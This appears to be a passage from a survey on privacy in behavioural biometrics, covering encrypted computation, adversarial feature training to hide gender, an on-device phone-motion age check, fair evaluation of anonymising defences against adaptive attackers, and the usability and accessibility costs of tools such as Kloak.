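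Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers that it can't read. In one common type, the server can combine an encrypted 95 and an encrypted 80 into an encrypted 175, which only the holder of the decryption key can read. Šeděnka, Balagani and colleagues used it in a system that turns a person's typing into a cryptographic key (*Privacy-Preserving Population-Enhanced Biometric Key Generation from Free-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, 2014). The system relies on information about which typing measures best separate its users, and the encryption lets it update this information without reading any user's typing data.

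Encryption protects the input to a calculation but doesn't restrict its purpose. A company that designed the system to estimate age and held the key would get the estimate without seeing a keystroke.

A company can also train a model to produce features that are useful for one task but conceal an attribute. It trains two networks against each other. The first converts each log into a list of numbers, and the second tries to predict, say, gender from that list. Training adjusts the first network to reduce

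error on the useful task − λ × error of the gender predictor,

where λ sets how much weight to give to concealment. A bank could use this method on its login checks, since Khan and colleagues found that such models encode gender without anyone intending it.

The survey cites a study of voice recordings in which Nelus and colleagues tried to hide speakers' identity while keeping their gender recognisable. Identification fell from 61% to 26%, while gender recognition fell by only 1%. A bank would need to hide gender and keep identity, which might be harder if the same habits reveal both.

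Training features to hide gender defeats only the predictor used in that training, so a different model trained later on the finished features may still infer gender from them. The company also has to decide beforehand which attributes to hide, and needs people's labels for each one. Removing measures by hand can also fail, because the remaining movement data may carry the same information. In another study from the survey, researchers recorded people walking in motion-capture suits and deleted everything except the movement of the head. A model still identified nearly 60% of the walkers.

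### An age check that sends only the answer

A company may not need the log if the user's device can make the prediction and send only the result. *A-GE* (Gharib, Cascone and Zizi, 2026) describes an age check that works this way, built for phones by their company, Aerendir Mobile. It uses the phone's motion sensors instead of a keyboard or mouse. While someone holds the phone, the software records a few seconds of small movements, calculates statistics such as the dominant frequency, and decides whether the person is above a chosen age between 14 and 21. The app or website receives that answer, and the sensor data stays on the phone.

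Gharib and colleagues developed the system with 273 people and tested it on 359 others. With an age limit of 16 and five seconds of data, it was right 89% of the time on a test with equal numbers above and below the limit. The best result for that limit, 93.8%, came from trying many combinations of recording time and sampling rate. Both percentages are consistent with a test group of 146, in which they would differ by only seven people. In the breakdown by gender, the system wrongly placed eight of 32 adult women below the limit.

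They also checked what else the same six seconds of motion could reveal. One model predicted gender with an AUC of 0.807, well above the 0.65 that Leiva and colleagues got from mouse data. Another estimated exact age with an average error of 8.5 years. Predictions of which hand held the phone were poor, with an AUC of 0.614. The yes-or-no answer discloses little, but the motion data behind it is sensitive, so the user's privacy depends on the software never sending that data anywhere. On the web, the site may supply that software and could change it at any time.

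Even the answers can reveal more than intended. An app that asked about every age limit from 14 to 21 could estimate the user's age from where the answers changed from yes to no. To prevent this, the phone could let each app ask about only one limit.

Processing on the device also makes cheating easier. Gharib and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the sensors or the software, since a child who did so could play back an adult's recording. They plan to add a certificate that would prove the answer came from a genuine measurement, but a child could still hand the phone to a parent.

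### Testing a defence

Most evaluations of defences against face and gait recognition use a recognition model trained on unprotected data. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Hanisch, Todt and colleagues, 2023) argues that this greatly overestimates the protection. Its example is a defence that always rearranges the blocks of a photo in the same way. An ordinary face recogniser fails completely on the rearranged photos, but anyone who knows the rearrangement can reverse it. Adding 20 ms to every dwell time would be just as easy to undo.

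The table compares the two kinds of attacker. The last row comes from the survey's account of a defence that alters voices. In that row, a lower equal error rate means the attacker is more successful.

| Defence and measure | No defence | Model trained on ordinary data | Model trained on defended data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra mouse points, age (AUC) | 0.712 | About 0.5 | 0.607 |
| Extra mouse points, gender (AUC) | 0.650 | About 0.5 | 0.631 |
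| Kloak, identity (KeyTrac score) | 92–94% | 15–19% | 36–42% |
| Altered voice, identity (equal error rate) | 3% | 26% | 5% |

A fair test of a defence starts by specifying what the logs are meant to be used for. Suppose the shop wants to detect which checkout field makes customers give up, and can do so correctly 80% of the time with full logs. The researcher applies the defence and measures this accuracy again. Otherwise, a defence could get a perfect privacy score by deleting all the data.

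The researcher then trains an adaptive attacker on defended logs from people of known age and gender, and tests it on defended logs from other people. *SEBA* (2024), a framework for such tests, assumes that the attacker knows the defence and all its settings but not its secrets, such as the random delays it drew. Hanisch and colleagues recommend trying several kinds of model, because the best one on ordinary data may not be the best on defended data. They also found that training on defended data does not always strengthen the attacker. It helped against eight of ten face defences, made almost no difference against one, and did worse than training on ordinary data against the other. A careful researcher therefore tests attackers trained both ways and reports the stronger one's results.

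Hanisch and colleagues also recommend testing on people who are easy to tell apart, since they are the hardest to protect. For age, the test group would include teenagers and people over 70, not only adults in their thirties. The final report should give the shop's accuracy and the attacker's AUC together, with a range for each. For example, it might report that accuracy fell from 80% to 76% and AUC from 0.71 to 0.55.

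### What defences cost their users

Lag slows people down and causes more errors, and the Whonix guide warns that Kloak can make typing substantially harder. The lag is likely to be a greater burden for someone who navigates by keyboard with a screen reader, because Kloak delays each command as well as each letter.

Systems that evaluate people by their movements can also exclude disabled users. Condrey points out that the timing of input from an eye-gaze device or a switch reflects the equipment more than the person. A-GE rejects recordings with too much motion, so it might repeatedly reject those of someone with a strong tremor. Gharib and colleagues don't report testing this.

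Noise that hides a person's typing rhythm from advertisers also hides it from a bank that uses it to verify customers. When the Keyboard Privacy extension came out, Threatpost noted that some websites, particularly in the UK, used typing patterns to check who was logging in. A customer using the extension might look like an intruder and have to prove their identity another way. Leiva and colleagues' extension lets users switch it off for chosen sites. This solves the problem but gives those sites the full record.

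A rare defence can also make its user conspicuous. Kloak is meant to make its users look like one another, as Tor does, rather than like natural typists. According to the Whonix guide, typing software can easily detect its use. The defence therefore works only if enough people use it. If one person in 100,000 used such a tool, a forum with 5,000 members would probably have no more than one user, whose odd typing rhythm would identify them at every visit. Monaco and Tappert describe this as a major limitation of their method.

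The tool could also reveal the attribute it was meant to hide. If most people who installed it were young men, a site could guess that a user was young and male just by detecting the tool. A protection that a browser applied to all its users by default would avoid both problems.
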